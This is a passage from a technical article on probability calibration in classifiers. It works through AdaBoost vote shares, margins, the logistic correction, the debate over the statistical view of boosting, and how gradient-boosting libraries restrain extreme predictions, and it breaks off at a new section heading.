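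Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, which the scikit-learn guide had described as well calibrated by default because it minimises log loss. Half their cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive case is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The logistic curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability of about 0.81 at x = 1, where the true probability jumps from 0.5 to 1. Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss would be higher.

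A decision tree can replace any predicted probability with another by changing the values in its leaves, so a tree that minimises a proper loss over the whole population should be calibrated. With a finite sample, a leaf may contain only a few cases, so its share of positives may be far from the true probability. This is consistent with the poor probability estimates from single trees in the 2005 comparison.

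A neural network cannot easily produce arbitrary jumps between nearby outputs. For networks, Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual adjustments, in which the changes to two predictions differ by no more than the predictions themselves do. They measure calibration with the smooth calibration error, S. This is the largest average value of (y − q) × h(q), with y coded 0 or 1, over all functions h that stay between −1 and 1 and vary equally gradually. If G is the largest reduction in expected squared error that a gradual adjustment can achieve, then

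S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

If no gradual adjustment can lower the squared error by more than 0.01, S is at most 0.1. Conversely, the second inequality implies that such adjustments can only slightly lower the squared error of a nearly calibrated model. Similar bounds hold for log loss when the adjustments are applied to the log-odds.

This may explain why networks can be calibrated without reaching the true probabilities. A few extra layers can carry out a gradual adjustment, so a network trained until such adjustments no longer easily reduce its loss should have a small S. Błasiok and colleagues present this argument as a heuristic but also prove a formal version. Suppose training minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. If every gradual adjustment produces a model in the same family and adds at most 1 to the complexity, then S is at most √λ.

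*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) extends the argument to multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. The adjustment may then depend on a case's attributes as well as its prediction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the equivalence to many classes and applies it to language models' answers.

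All these conditions concern the expected loss on new cases. A network that has memorised a small training set may be unable to reduce its loss on that set any further, even though its loss on new data could still fall a great deal. Błasiok and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile their theory with the overconfident networks that Guo and colleagues found in 2017. Menon and colleagues note that even a simple model, logistic regression, gives biased probabilities for rare classes when training data are limited.

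Two later papers derive guarantees for finite training data. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) studies training with a penalty on the squared size of the fitted function, a standard way to keep a model simple. On the training data, S is at most the square root of the penalty's strength plus the amount by which training misses the minimum. The bound for new cases adds terms for the richness of the model family and the sample size.

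Their result also has a demanding condition: the family must contain every gradual adjustment of its members. For models built on the Laplace kernel, Fujisawa and Futami prove that this condition holds with one input but fails with several. For the Gaussian kernel, another common choice, it fails even with one input. A guarantee still exists when the condition fails, but the bound shrinks more slowly as the amount of data grows.

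*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) bounds S for boosted trees trained on log loss. The smallest S reached on the training data during T rounds of boosting is at most a constant divided by T + 2. The bound for new cases has additional terms that shrink with more data but grow with tree depth. The proof requires trees at least as deep as the number of attributes, which is far deeper than most boosted trees, though Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that shallow trees are often well calibrated in practice. The guarantee applies to probabilities computed by applying the logistic function to the boosted score, so it does not cover AdaBoost's vote share.

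## Why AdaBoost's weighted vote stays near the middle

The boosted trees in the 2005 comparison gave vote shares as probabilities, and these shares rarely came near 0 or 1, even when the classes were well separated. This is because AdaBoost trains each new classifier mainly on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong, which makes the classifiers disagree.

### One round of AdaBoost

AdaBoost starts by giving every training case the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, describe each round as follows:

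1. Train a base classifier, such as a stump or a tree, on the weighted cases.
2. Add up the weights of the cases it gets wrong. This sum is the weighted error e.
3. Give the classifier the vote weight α = ½ log((1 − e) / e).
4. Multiply the weight of each case it got wrong by exp(α) and of each case it got right by exp(−α). Then rescale the weights so that they again add up to 1.

A classifier with a weighted error of 0.1 gets a vote weight of 1.10. The vote weight falls to 0.42 at an error of 0.3, to 0.10 at 0.45, and to 0 at 0.5, the error of random guessing.

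After the reweighting, the cases the classifier got wrong hold exactly half the total weight. Before rescaling, their weights add up to e × exp(α) = √(e(1 − e)), and the weights of the other cases add up to (1 − e) × exp(−α), which is the same number. On the new weights the classifier is no better than random guessing, so the next classifier has to differ from it to be useful.

The version of AdaBoost in Friedman and colleagues omits the factor ½ and raises only the weights of the misclassified cases. After rescaling, the case weights are the same as in the version with the ½. Every vote weight doubles, so the vote shares don't change.

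After several rounds, the multiplications make a case's weight proportional to its exponential loss, exp(−yF), where F is the sum of the votes so far, each counted as α or −α.

### Three rounds on eight cases

Take eight cases with a single attribute x, which runs from 1 to 8. Cases 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 are positive, and cases 4, 5 and 8 are negative. No single stump can classify all eight correctly.

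In round 1 every case weighs 0.125. The stump "positive if x is at most 3" gets cases 6 and 7 wrong, so e = 0.25 and α = 0.549. (The stump "positive if x is at most 7" would do equally well.)

In round 2, cases 6 and 7 each have weight 0.25, and the other six each have weight 0.083. The best stump is now "positive if x is at most 7". It gets cases 4 and 5 wrong, so e = 0.167 and α = 0.805.

In round 3, cases 4 and 5 weigh 0.25 each, cases 6 and 7 weigh 0.15 each, and cases 1, 2, 3 and 8 weigh 0.05 each. The best stump is "positive if x is above 5". It gets cases 1, 2, 3 and 8 wrong, so e = 0.20 and α = 0.693.

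The three vote weights add up to 2.047. Case 6 has the votes of the second and third stumps, so its vote share is (0.805 + 0.693) / 2.047 = 0.73. The table gives the share of the vote for the correct class after each round, and the final vote share for the positive class:

| Cases | Class | Correct share, round 1 | Correct share, round 2 | Correct share, round 3 | Final vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
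| 1, 2, 3 | positive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4, 5 | negative | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 6, 7 | positive | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 8 | negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Average of all eight | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | |

After three rounds the vote classifies all eight cases correctly, yet every vote share lies between 0.34 and 0.73.

### The average sinks with the voters' accuracy

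The third stump had a weighted error of only 20%, but it got four of the eight cases wrong. Its plain accuracy, which counts every case equally, was 50%, and plain accuracy determines the average vote share.

For one case, the correct share is the total α of the classifiers that get it right, divided by the total α of all classifiers. Averaging this over a set of cases means counting, for each classifier, how often it is right. The result is

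average correct share = Σ αₜaₜ / Σ αₜ

where aₜ is the plain accuracy of classifier t on those cases. In the example the three stumps hold 27%, 39% and 34% of the vote and have accuracies of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, which gives the 0.67 in the table. The formula is exact for any set of cases, including test cases, and for any weighted vote.

An ensemble can therefore classify every case correctly while its average correct share is no higher than the accuracy of its members. Later members tend to be less accurate. Schapire and colleagues note that the weighted error usually rises over the rounds and may approach 0.5. A late classifier is fitted mainly to a few hard cases, often at the expense of the many easy ones. Its unweighted accuracy need not fall, but the easy cases have so little weight by then that errors on them barely affect the weighted error.

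Late classifiers also have small vote weights, but there are many of them. Suppose the first stump is 80% accurate and has a vote weight of 0.69, and 500 later stumps average 58% accuracy and have a vote weight of 0.05 each. The first stump then has less than 3% of the total vote, and the correct class gets an average share of 0.59.

The effect is strongest for stumps, because a single split seldom classifies much more than half the cases correctly once the weights have shifted toward the hard cases. A full tree can handle the hard cases and still get most of the easy ones right. This fits the 2005 histograms, in which predictions from boosted stumps were more concentrated near the centre than those from boosted trees.

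A vote share can reach 0.95 only if the classifiers that vote against hold no more than 5% of the total weight. If the vote classifies every case correctly, the correct class gets a share of at least 0.5 in each case. If that share averages 0.6, at most 22% of the cases can reach 0.95.

Nor does a vote share estimate a probability, even when boosting finds the score that minimises the exponential loss. For a case with a true probability of 0.95, that score is F = 1.47. If A is the total vote weight, the vote share is

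½ × (1 + F / A)

With a total weight of 2.05, as in the example, the vote share would be 0.86, but with a total of 20, after many more rounds, the same score would give 0.54. Dividing by the total weight discards the size of the score, which the logistic correction uses.

### Easy cases lose margin to hard ones

An average of 0.67 could come from unanimous votes on easy cases and close votes on hard ones, but the histogram would then have many values near 0 and 1. We need the margin to explain why the vote shares bunch together. For two classes, the margin is twice the correct class's share of the vote, minus 1.

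Between rounds 2 and 3 of the example, the correct share of the vote fell from 1.00 to 0.66 for cases 1, 2, 3 and 8, and rose from 0.41 to 0.61 for cases 4 and 5. The average margin fell from 0.50 to 0.33, but the smallest margin rose from −0.19 to 0.21. This trade was worthwhile because, before round 3, the two hardest cases had a combined weight of 0.50, while the four easy cases had a combined weight of 0.20.

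Schapire and colleagues boosted decision trees on a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes. After five rounds the ensemble made no errors on the training data, yet its test error kept falling, from 8.4% after 5 rounds to 3.1% after 1,000. They used margins to explain this drop, since the smallest margins kept growing after the training error reached zero. After 5 rounds, 7.7% of the training cases had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

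On all three datasets that Schapire and colleagues examined, boosting trees reduced the margins of easy cases so much that even the largest ended well below 1. Bagging the same kind of tree gave as many as half the cases a margin of exactly 1, meaning every tree voted for the correct class. Both methods combined 1,000 trees by voting, so voting alone doesn't remove the extreme values. Boosting stumps produced no large margins, which Schapire and colleagues attribute to the stumps' higher training errors.

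They also proved a bound on the share of training cases with a margin of at most θ. Each round multiplies the bound by

2√(e^(1 − θ) × (1 − e)^(1 + θ))

With a weighted error of 0.3 in every round and θ = 0.1, this factor is 0.956. After 100 rounds, at most 1.1% of the training cases have a margin of 0.1 or less. A margin of 0.1 means that only 55% of the weighted vote goes to the correct class. The bound therefore guarantees that nearly all training cases end up on the correct side of 0.5, but not that they end up far from it.

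### The limit set by the base classifiers

How large the smallest margin can become depends on the quality of the base classifiers, measured here by their edge. A classifier with weighted error e has an edge of 1 − 2e, which is its weighted accuracy minus its weighted error. A coin flip has an edge of 0, and a perfect classifier has an edge of 1.

Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2007), in *Analysis of Boosting Algorithms Using the Smooth Margin Function*, arrange the problem as a table with a row for each case and a column for each base classifier. An entry is 1 if the classifier gets the case right and −1 otherwise. A case's margin is the average of its row, weighted by the vote weights, and a classifier's edge is the average of its column, weighted by the case weights.

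If we average over both rows and columns, the order makes no difference. The smallest margin can't exceed that overall average, and the largest edge can't be below it. So for any vote weights and any case weights, the smallest margin is at most the largest edge. The min-max theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, adds that the best choices on each side meet. In the form that Rätsch and Warmuth (2005), in *Efficient Margin Maximizing with Boosting*, give for boosting:

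largest achievable smallest margin = smallest achievable largest edge

The right-hand side is the best base classifier's edge under the case weights that make that edge smallest. If some weighting gives every stump an error of at least 0.4, and so an edge of at most 0.2, then no vote among those stumps can give every training case a margin above 0.2. At least one case will have a correct share of 0.6 or less, however long boosting runs.

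For the eight cases, the hardest weighting puts a third of the weight on cases 4 and 5 together, a third on cases 6 and 7, and a third on the remaining four. Every stump then has an error of at least 1/3, so no weighted vote of stumps can give every case a margin above 1/3. Equal votes for the three stumps from the example reach this limit, because exactly two of the three classify each case correctly. The resulting ensemble makes no errors and gives every positive case a vote share of 0.67 and every negative case 0.33.

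AdaBoost doesn't always reach this optimum. Earlier work had shown that it eventually attains at least half the maximum margin, and Rätsch and Warmuth sharpened that result. Rudin and colleagues then proved that the sharper bound can't be improved. They also showed that the edges largely determine the result. If every base classifier has the same edge r, the smallest margin tends to

−log(1 − r²) / log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

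which gives the following values:

| Weighted error in every round | Edge | Smallest margin in the long run | Correct share of the hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Even when every base classifier has a weighted error of only 5%, the correct class gets a 0.78 share of the weighted vote on the hardest training cases. The formula doesn't cover the other cases, which could in principle have much larger margins.

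### Breiman's equalizer

Leo Breiman called AdaBoost "an equalizer" in his published comment on the article by Friedman and colleagues. He ran AdaBoost for a while and then calculated, for each training case, the weighted proportion of trees that got it wrong. In all the datasets he had looked at, this proportion was nearly the same across the whole training set.

When a case has little weight in AdaBoost, it collects wrong votes until its weight rises and the next trees have to fit it again. Breiman rejected the usual account that AdaBoost concentrates on the hard cases and ignores the easy ones, and admitted that he was partly to blame for it.

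If the weighted proportion of wrong votes were exactly 0.25 for every training case, the positive class would get 0.75 of the weighted vote on every positive case and 0.25 on every negative one. A histogram of these shares would have two spikes, at 0.25 and 0.75, and nothing near 0 or 1.

Breiman tested whether equalizing made AdaBoost accurate by writing an algorithm, arc-equal, that only pushed each case's proportion of wrong votes towards a common target. He took the target from a run of AdaBoost on the same data. Over 50 repetitions, each with a different 10% of the data held out, arc-equal's test error was always nearly the same as AdaBoost's. He still found it a mystery why equalizing should lead to a low test error.

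His evidence is empirical and covers only training cases. Rudin and colleagues proved a narrower version for runs in which AdaBoost repeats the same sequence of classifiers in a cycle. If all the edges in the cycle are identical, the classifiers misclassify all of the hardest cases equally often. In plots by Schapire and colleagues, margins also vary less with boosting than with bagging, but they still vary. "Nearly the same" is therefore best read as a tendency.

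### The histograms round by round

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana plotted the test-set predictions of boosted trees on COV_TYPE, the forest-cover problem, after 1, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 1,024 rounds. With more rounds, the predictions moved away from 0 and 1 and gathered on both sides of 0.5, and the reliability diagrams became S-shaped.

Part of the early movement comes simply from adding trees. Under the vote-share formula, a single tree can only give a case 0 or 1, and four trees can give at most 16 different values, so the extreme values at the start reflect the small number of trees rather than strong evidence about the cases. But the number of trees can't explain the whole change, since a thousand trees that agreed with each other would still give vote shares of 0 or 1. The later trees must have voted against the earlier ones on a large part of the test set.

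These plots vary only the number of rounds, with the problem, the loss and the type of tree held fixed. They are therefore better evidence about the cause of the central cluster than a comparison between boosted trees and neural networks, though they cover only one problem. They are also evidence against the idea that exponential loss makes predictions moderate. Training reduced the same loss throughout, and the predictions became more moderate only because each new tree diluted the vote.

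### Averaging in random forests

Random forests don't reweight cases, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attributed their milder clustering near the middle to averaging tree outputs that can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose half the trees in a forest overestimate the probability by 0.2 and the other half underestimate it by 0.2, except where these limits cut them off. For a case with a true probability of 0.5, the outputs are 0.7 and 0.3, so the errors cancel and the average is correct. For a true probability of 0.9, the outputs are 1.0 and 0.7, and the average is only 0.85 because the limit reduces the overestimate but not the underestimate. For a true probability of 0, the limit removes the underestimate entirely, so the outputs are 0.2 and 0 and the average is 0.1.

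The formula for the average share of correct votes also applies to a random forest if its trees vote instead of giving probabilities. Restricting the choice of attributes makes each tree less accurate than an ordinary one, so the average share falls accordingly.

Adding trees affects random forests and boosting differently. All trees in a forest come from the same random procedure, so the thousandth is as accurate on average as the first. Adding trees makes the forest's average more stable but doesn't move it closer to 0.5. In boosting, each tree depends on the mistakes of earlier trees, and predictions can move closer to 0.5 as the number of rounds grows.

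### Probabilities from AdaBoost in scikit-learn

Current software doesn't necessarily report the plain vote share. The documentation of scikit-learn describes AdaBoost's class probabilities as a weighted mean of the probabilities from the individual classifiers. The code, in scikit-learn's *Weight Boosting* module as of June 2026, does something else. It divides the weighted sum of votes by the total vote weight and then applies softmax. For two classes and a vote share v, this works out to

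p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(2v − 1)))

The formula resembles the logistic correction but uses 2v − 1 instead of the full score F, which has no upper limit. Because the code has already divided by the total weight, 2v − 1 always lies between −1 and 1, so the probability can only range from 0.119 to 0.881.

The formula barely changes vote shares near the middle of the scale. A share of 0.60 stays at 0.60, and 0.75 becomes 0.73. It pulls shares near the ends inwards, so 0.90 becomes 0.83 and a unanimous 1.00 becomes 0.88. Because no probability can exceed 0.88, a user who acts only on probabilities above 0.9 would never act. Even if every vote were unanimous and correct, the log loss would be 0.127 per case.

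By default, scikit-learn's AdaBoost runs for up to 50 rounds and uses stumps, the kind of base classifier with the strongest central cluster. Replacing the stumps with fully grown trees can produce a very different histogram. If the first tree classifies all the training cases correctly, training stops after one round. The ensemble is then a single tree, and every new case gets a probability of either 0.119 or 0.881.

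## Boosted scores read as log-odds, from AdaBoost to XGBoost

The logistic correction, which Friedman and colleagues proposed in 2000, reads AdaBoost's full score F as half the log-odds, without first dividing it by the total vote weight:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2F))

With this formula, the trees that produced a cluster near 0.5 in the 2005 comparison often give predictions near 0 and 1.

### One set of votes, two probabilities

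Suppose AdaBoost runs for 100 rounds and every classifier has a weighted error of 0.3, so each vote has a weight of 0.42. If 65 classifiers vote positive on a case and 35 vote negative, the vote share is 0.65. The score is 30 × 0.4236 = 12.7, and the logistic correction gives a probability that differs from 1 by about 1 in 10¹¹. Other splits of the vote give:

| Positive votes out of 100 | Vote share | Score F | Corrected probability |
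|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.845 |
| 52 | 0.52 | 1.69 | 0.967 |
| 55 | 0.55 | 4.24 | 0.9998 |
| 65 | 0.65 | 12.71 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹² |

Only cases with 48 to 52 positive votes get a corrected probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

A classifier with an error rate of 0.3 has odds of 7 to 3 of being right. If every classifier has this error rate, the logistic correction multiplies the odds by 7/3 for each positive vote and divides them by 7/3 for each negative vote, so a surplus of 30 positive votes gives odds of (7/3)³⁰. These odds would be correct if the two classes were equally common, every classifier got 70% of each class right, and their mistakes were independent. But boosted classifiers all learn from the same training cases, and each depends on the mistakes of the earlier ones, so multiplying their odds can count the same evidence many times, as naive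 Bayes does with duplicated attributes.

The two formulas are related by F = A(2v − 1), where v is the vote share and A is the total vote weight. The corrected probability is therefore a logistic curve in v with a slope of 4A, which is 169 in this example. A slope of about 15 would be enough to correct the underconfident predictions in the background section's invented table. Every round adds to A and makes the curve steeper, even if the new classifier adds no information about the case.

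The two formulas differ much less after only a few rounds. In the three-round example with eight cases, the vote shares range from 0.34 to 0.73, and the logistic correction gives probabilities from 0.21 to 0.87.

### Why the scores keep growing

The exponential loss of a correctly classified case falls as its score moves away from 0, but the loss never reaches 0. Once a model classifies every training case correctly, moving the scores farther from 0 always lowers the loss.

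In the eight-case example, some stump has a weighted error of at most 1/3 whatever the case weights, so each round multiplies the average exponential loss by at most 2√(1/3 × 2/3) = 0.943. After 100 rounds the average loss is below 0.003, and the logistic correction gives every case's correct class a probability of at least 0.9995. After 1,000 rounds these probabilities are within 10⁻⁴⁹ of 1. Yet the vote share for the correct class on the hardest case can never exceed 0.67.

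Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, show that boosting approximately minimises its loss under a limit on the total size of the vote weights, and that further rounds relax the limit. On separable data, the solution converges to a boundary that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The vote weights therefore settle into fixed proportions while their total keeps growing. The vote share depends only on the proportions, so it levels off even as the log-odds, which also depend on the total, keep growing in magnitude.

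Their result covers log loss as well as exponential loss, so switching from one to the other doesn't stop the growth.

When the model can't separate the training data, the scores have a limit. If four training cases have identical attributes and three of them are positive, their best score under exponential loss is ½ log 3 = 0.55, however long training runs. Such data are less common than one might expect, because boosted trees can eventually separate any training set in which at least one attribute has a different value for every case (Mease, Wyner and Buja, 2007, *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation*). Even stumps can do this, though they usually need many more rounds.

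### Accurate classes with extreme probabilities

Mease and colleagues tested the logistic correction on simulated data, where the true probabilities are known. In one simulation, cases lie in a square with sides of 50 units. The probability of the positive class is 1 within 8 units of the centre, falls linearly to 0 at 28 units, and stays at 0 beyond that. They used 1,000 random cases and trees with eight leaves to train AdaBoost, with the logistic correction, and LogitBoost, which Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani designed to minimise log loss directly.

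After 5 rounds, both algorithms matched the true probabilities fairly well. After 800, nearly all of LogitBoost's predictions were below 0.1 or above 0.9, although the true probability is between those values in about 71% of the square. AdaBoost's predictions had also moved towards 0 and 1, but less far. The boundary where the predicted probability crosses 0.5 stayed accurate throughout.

In this simulation, log loss produced more extreme predictions than exponential loss. The two algorithms also set their step sizes differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

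Another simulation had ten attributes and 500 training cases. For test cases with true probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8, AdaBoost's score should be between 0.42 and 0.69. Their median score rose roughly in a straight line, and by round 800 it had passed 6, which corresponds to a probability above 0.99999. Mease and colleagues conclude that the choice of when to stop could alone produce any estimate above 0.5 for these cases.

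The damage depended on the amount of data and on how uncertain the cases really were. The table gives the mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities after 800 rounds. The "unavoidable error" is the share of cases that even a perfect model would misclassify:

| Attributes | Training cases | Unavoidable error | AdaBoost, corrected | LogitBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
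| 10 | 500 | 22% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 22% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 3% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 3% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

With ten attributes, 5,000 cases and little unavoidable error, both boosting algorithms beat the random forest. Most true probabilities in that setting are close to 0 or 1, so extreme predictions are usually right. With 1,000 attributes, the true probabilities are 0.03 and 0.97, and a constant prediction of 0.5 would have had an error of 0.22, lower than that of either boosting algorithm. With stumps, the error on these data rose more slowly, but it still rose from the first round.

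The real data included 208 sonar cases with 60 attributes each. AdaBoost misclassified 11% of the test cases and had a squared error of 0.11, while LogitBoost had 16% and 0.16. The two measures are equal when every prediction is 0 or 1, because each mistake then adds 1 to the total squared error and each correct prediction adds nothing.

Since AdaBoost was good at yes-or-no classification, Mease and colleagues combined many such classifications to estimate probabilities. If every negative case appears nine times in the training data, a case with a true probability of 0.9 has even odds in those data. A classifier trained on them therefore predicts whether the true probability is above 0.9. Nine classifiers, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, place each case in a probability band.

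Exact copies of the negative cases stop working after many rounds. Boosting treats all copies of a case the same way, so they act like one case with a larger starting weight, and the effect of the starting weights fades. Mease and colleagues solved this by adding a little random noise to the copies. In the simulation with 500 cases and a 22% unavoidable error, the squared error fell from 0.19 to 0.07. The method's formula can output only the values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, which also limits how extreme the predictions can be.

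### The dispute over the statistical view

In what its critics call the statistical view, AdaBoost fits an additive form of logistic regression by reducing exponential loss. The logistic correction follows from this view. Mease and Wyner (2008) argued in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* that the view led to bad practical advice and failed to explain why AdaBoost classifies so well.

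In their main simulation, every true probability was 0.1 or 0.9. With 200 training cases and eight-leaf trees, nearly all the corrected probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99 after only 10 rounds. The exponential loss on held-out cases rose throughout the 1,000 rounds, while the share of misclassified cases fell. Using the held-out loss to decide when to stop would have ended training after one round and produced a much worse classifier.

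In one of the six replies the journal published, Freund and Schapire, who invented AdaBoost, agreed with much of the criticism. They pointed out that if a model makes no training errors, multiplying its scores by a large constant drives the exponential loss towards 0 without changing any classifications. They also explained why classification is easier than estimating probabilities. If the true probability is 0.2, an estimate can be off by almost 0.3 and still be on the correct side of 0.5.

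Kristin Bennett traced LogitBoost's poor classification results to a numerical problem. After about 375 rounds in one experiment, the training loss was so small that the algorithm's steps became too large and no longer reduced it. Until then, LogitBoost had been competitive with AdaBoost. Her explanation accounts for the later rise in misclassified cases, but extreme probabilities can occur without a numerical failure. In her runs, AdaBoost with 16-leaf trees reduced the training loss below 10⁻³²², at which point the program tried to divide by zero.

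Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani defended the statistical view. In their reply, they repeated the main simulation with shrinkage, which multiplies each new tree's contribution by a small constant, here 0.1. Stumps with shrinkage classified best of the models they tried, although they wrote that the best way to restrain boosting depends on the problem. The probability estimates from these stumps were most accurate after 250 rounds, but they were now biased towards 0.5, even though the three researchers still used exponential loss and read the scores as log-odds.

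Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu considered early stopping essential for estimating probabilities. In their simulation with 100 training cases, LogitBoost with early stopping gave better probabilities than AdaBoost and another boosting method. Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov found that AdaBoost's probabilities were fair for as long as its classifications were at their best, and that the largest errors in the score were on easy cases, where they hardly matter. Mease and Wyner replied that errors in the probabilities themselves were largest near a true probability of 0.5. Both can be true because the logistic function is nearly flat at the ends, where raising the score F from 3 to 12 adds only 0.0025 to the probability.

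Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle agreed with the critics about classification but noted that some users need good probabilities more than a small gain in accuracy. A model tuned for good probabilities has to do reasonably well at every decision threshold, so it may do slightly worse at 0.5.

In their rejoinder, Mease and Wyner wrote that they did not disagree with Bühlmann and Yu about estimating probabilities, but they objected that the best stopping point is hard to find in practice and that stopping early can make the classifications worse. The two sides disagreed about why AdaBoost classifies well, but largely agreed that the logistic correction gives extreme and unreliable probabilities when boosting runs for many rounds without restraint.

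### The same correction on stumps and full trees

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had already compared the formulas on real data, in the companion paper to their 2005 study. They boosted five kinds of stumps for up to 8,192 rounds and ten kinds of full trees for up to 2,048 on the eight problems from that study. For each way of getting probabilities, they reported the best model's log loss on the test set. The averages over the eight problems are:

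| Way of getting probabilities | Stumps | Full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| Vote share with isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 |
| Logistic correction | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting trained on log loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |

(The values appear to use base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, even the Platt-scaled models would do worse on SLAC than a constant prediction of 0.5.)

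For stumps, the logistic correction lowered the loss on all eight problems and was almost as good as Platt scaling, which fits the slope of the curve on held-out cases. For full trees, it raised the loss on seven of the eight. On HS, the soybean problem, the loss rose from 0.41 to 0.60.

The fixed link function works for weak learners because stumps usually can't separate the training data within the available rounds, so their scores stay closer to realistic log-odds. Full trees separate the data quickly, and their corrected probabilities go to 0 or 1. Trees with two levels of splits did better than stumps, but the logistic correction already worked less well on them than Platt scaling did.

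Changing the loss function made less difference than changing the formula. With stumps, the logistic correction alone reduced the loss by 23%, and training on log loss instead of exponential loss then raised it by about 5%. With full trees, training on log loss also pushed predictions towards 0 and 1 and gave a slightly higher loss than the plain vote share. Choosing the best number of rounds, from as few as two, did not solve the problem.

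Full trees contained the information needed for good probabilities, since Platt scaling gave them the lowest loss in the table. But their training scores could not be used to set the steepness of the sigmoid, because a steeper sigmoid always fits separated data better.

### Gradient boosting on log loss

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the most widely used libraries for boosted trees, build on gradient boosting, which Friedman introduced in 2001. They normally minimise log loss on binary problems. Each leaf contains a number, rather than a vote for a class, and the model adds that number to the log-odds of every case that reaches the leaf. The ordinary logistic function then converts the total to a probability.

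In each round, the algorithm computes the current probability p of every training case and the difference y − p, with y coded 0 or 1. It then grows a tree that groups cases with similar differences. Suppose a leaf adds w to the log-odds of its cases. The total log loss changes by approximately

−Gw + ½Hw²

where G is the sum of y − p over the cases in the leaf and H is the sum of p(1 − p). The best step is w = G / H, which is also the step that LogitBoost uses.

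If a leaf has 20 cases, 15 of them positive, and each case has a current probability of 0.5, then G = 5, H = 5 and w = 1, which raises the probability to 0.73. If later trees keep the same cases together, they raise it to 0.75, where G is 0 and the steps end.

A leaf with only positive cases has no such end point. If its cases share the same probability p, the best step is 1/p, so their log-odds rise by more than 1 every round for as long as training continues. In AdaBoost, a vote from a classifier with a weighted error of 0.4 changes the log-odds by only 0.41. This difference may partly explain why LogitBoost gave more extreme predictions than AdaBoost in the circle simulation.

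### How the libraries restrain the scores

Shrinkage multiplies every step by a learning rate, such as 0.1, which slows the growth of the log-odds but doesn't stop it. In a leaf with only positive cases, 100 rounds at a rate of 0.1 take the log-odds about as far as 10 rounds at full size. Bühlmann and Yu said more generally that shrinkage cannot eliminate overfitting. It helps because the model takes a different and usually better path, and because many small steps make it easier to stop at a good point.

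A leaf penalty changes the growth itself. *Data-Driven Approximation of Binary-State Network Reliability Function*, a 2025 paper that compares several learning methods, gives XGBoost's penalty for each tree as

γT + ½λ × (sum of the squared leaf values)

where T is the number of leaves. The first part makes the algorithm reject splits that reduce the loss too little. The second changes the best step from G / H to

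w = G / (H + λ)

In a leaf with one positive case at p = 0.5, a penalty of λ = 1 reduces the step from 2 to 0.4. With 20 such cases, it reduces the step only to 1.67. The penalty therefore shrinks steps most in small leaves, which are the most likely to reflect chance.

The penalty also has a growing effect on confident predictions. As p approaches 1, both G and H shrink towards 0, but λ stays the same, so the steps become smaller and smaller. The next table follows 20 positive training cases that share a leaf in every round. They start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1:

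| Rounds | Probability without a leaf penalty | Probability with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.99998 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.9995 |

Without the penalty, the log-odds eventually rise by 0.1 per round. The penalty slows their growth to about that of the logarithm of the number of rounds. They still have no upper limit, but in practice training ends long before the predictions become unreasonably extreme.

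Early stopping, unlike shrinkage and the leaf penalty, depends on how often such predictions are right on new cases. The user sets some cases aside, measures the log loss on them after each round and keeps the model from the round where the loss was lowest. If 1% of new cases in that leaf's region are negative, the held-out loss there is lowest when the prediction is 0.99, which the leaf reaches after about 40 rounds without the penalty and about 90 with it. But all regions share one stopping point, so some predictions may still be too moderate when others are already too extreme. And in simulations like those of Mease and Wyner, where the held-out loss rises from the first round, early stopping helps little unless the steps are also smaller.

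Shallow trees and a minimum number of cases per leaf also help, because they make it harder to isolate a few cases of one class. The default minimum in gbm, an early gradient boosting package for the programming language R, is 10.

CatBoost also offers ordered boosting. An ordinary boosted model computes the error y − p on cases it has already trained on, so its errors look smaller than they would on new cases. Ordered boosting puts the training cases in a random order and computes each case's error with a model trained only on earlier cases.

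All of these settings can change how far predictions spread while the loss and the link function stay the same.

### Calibration of current boosted trees

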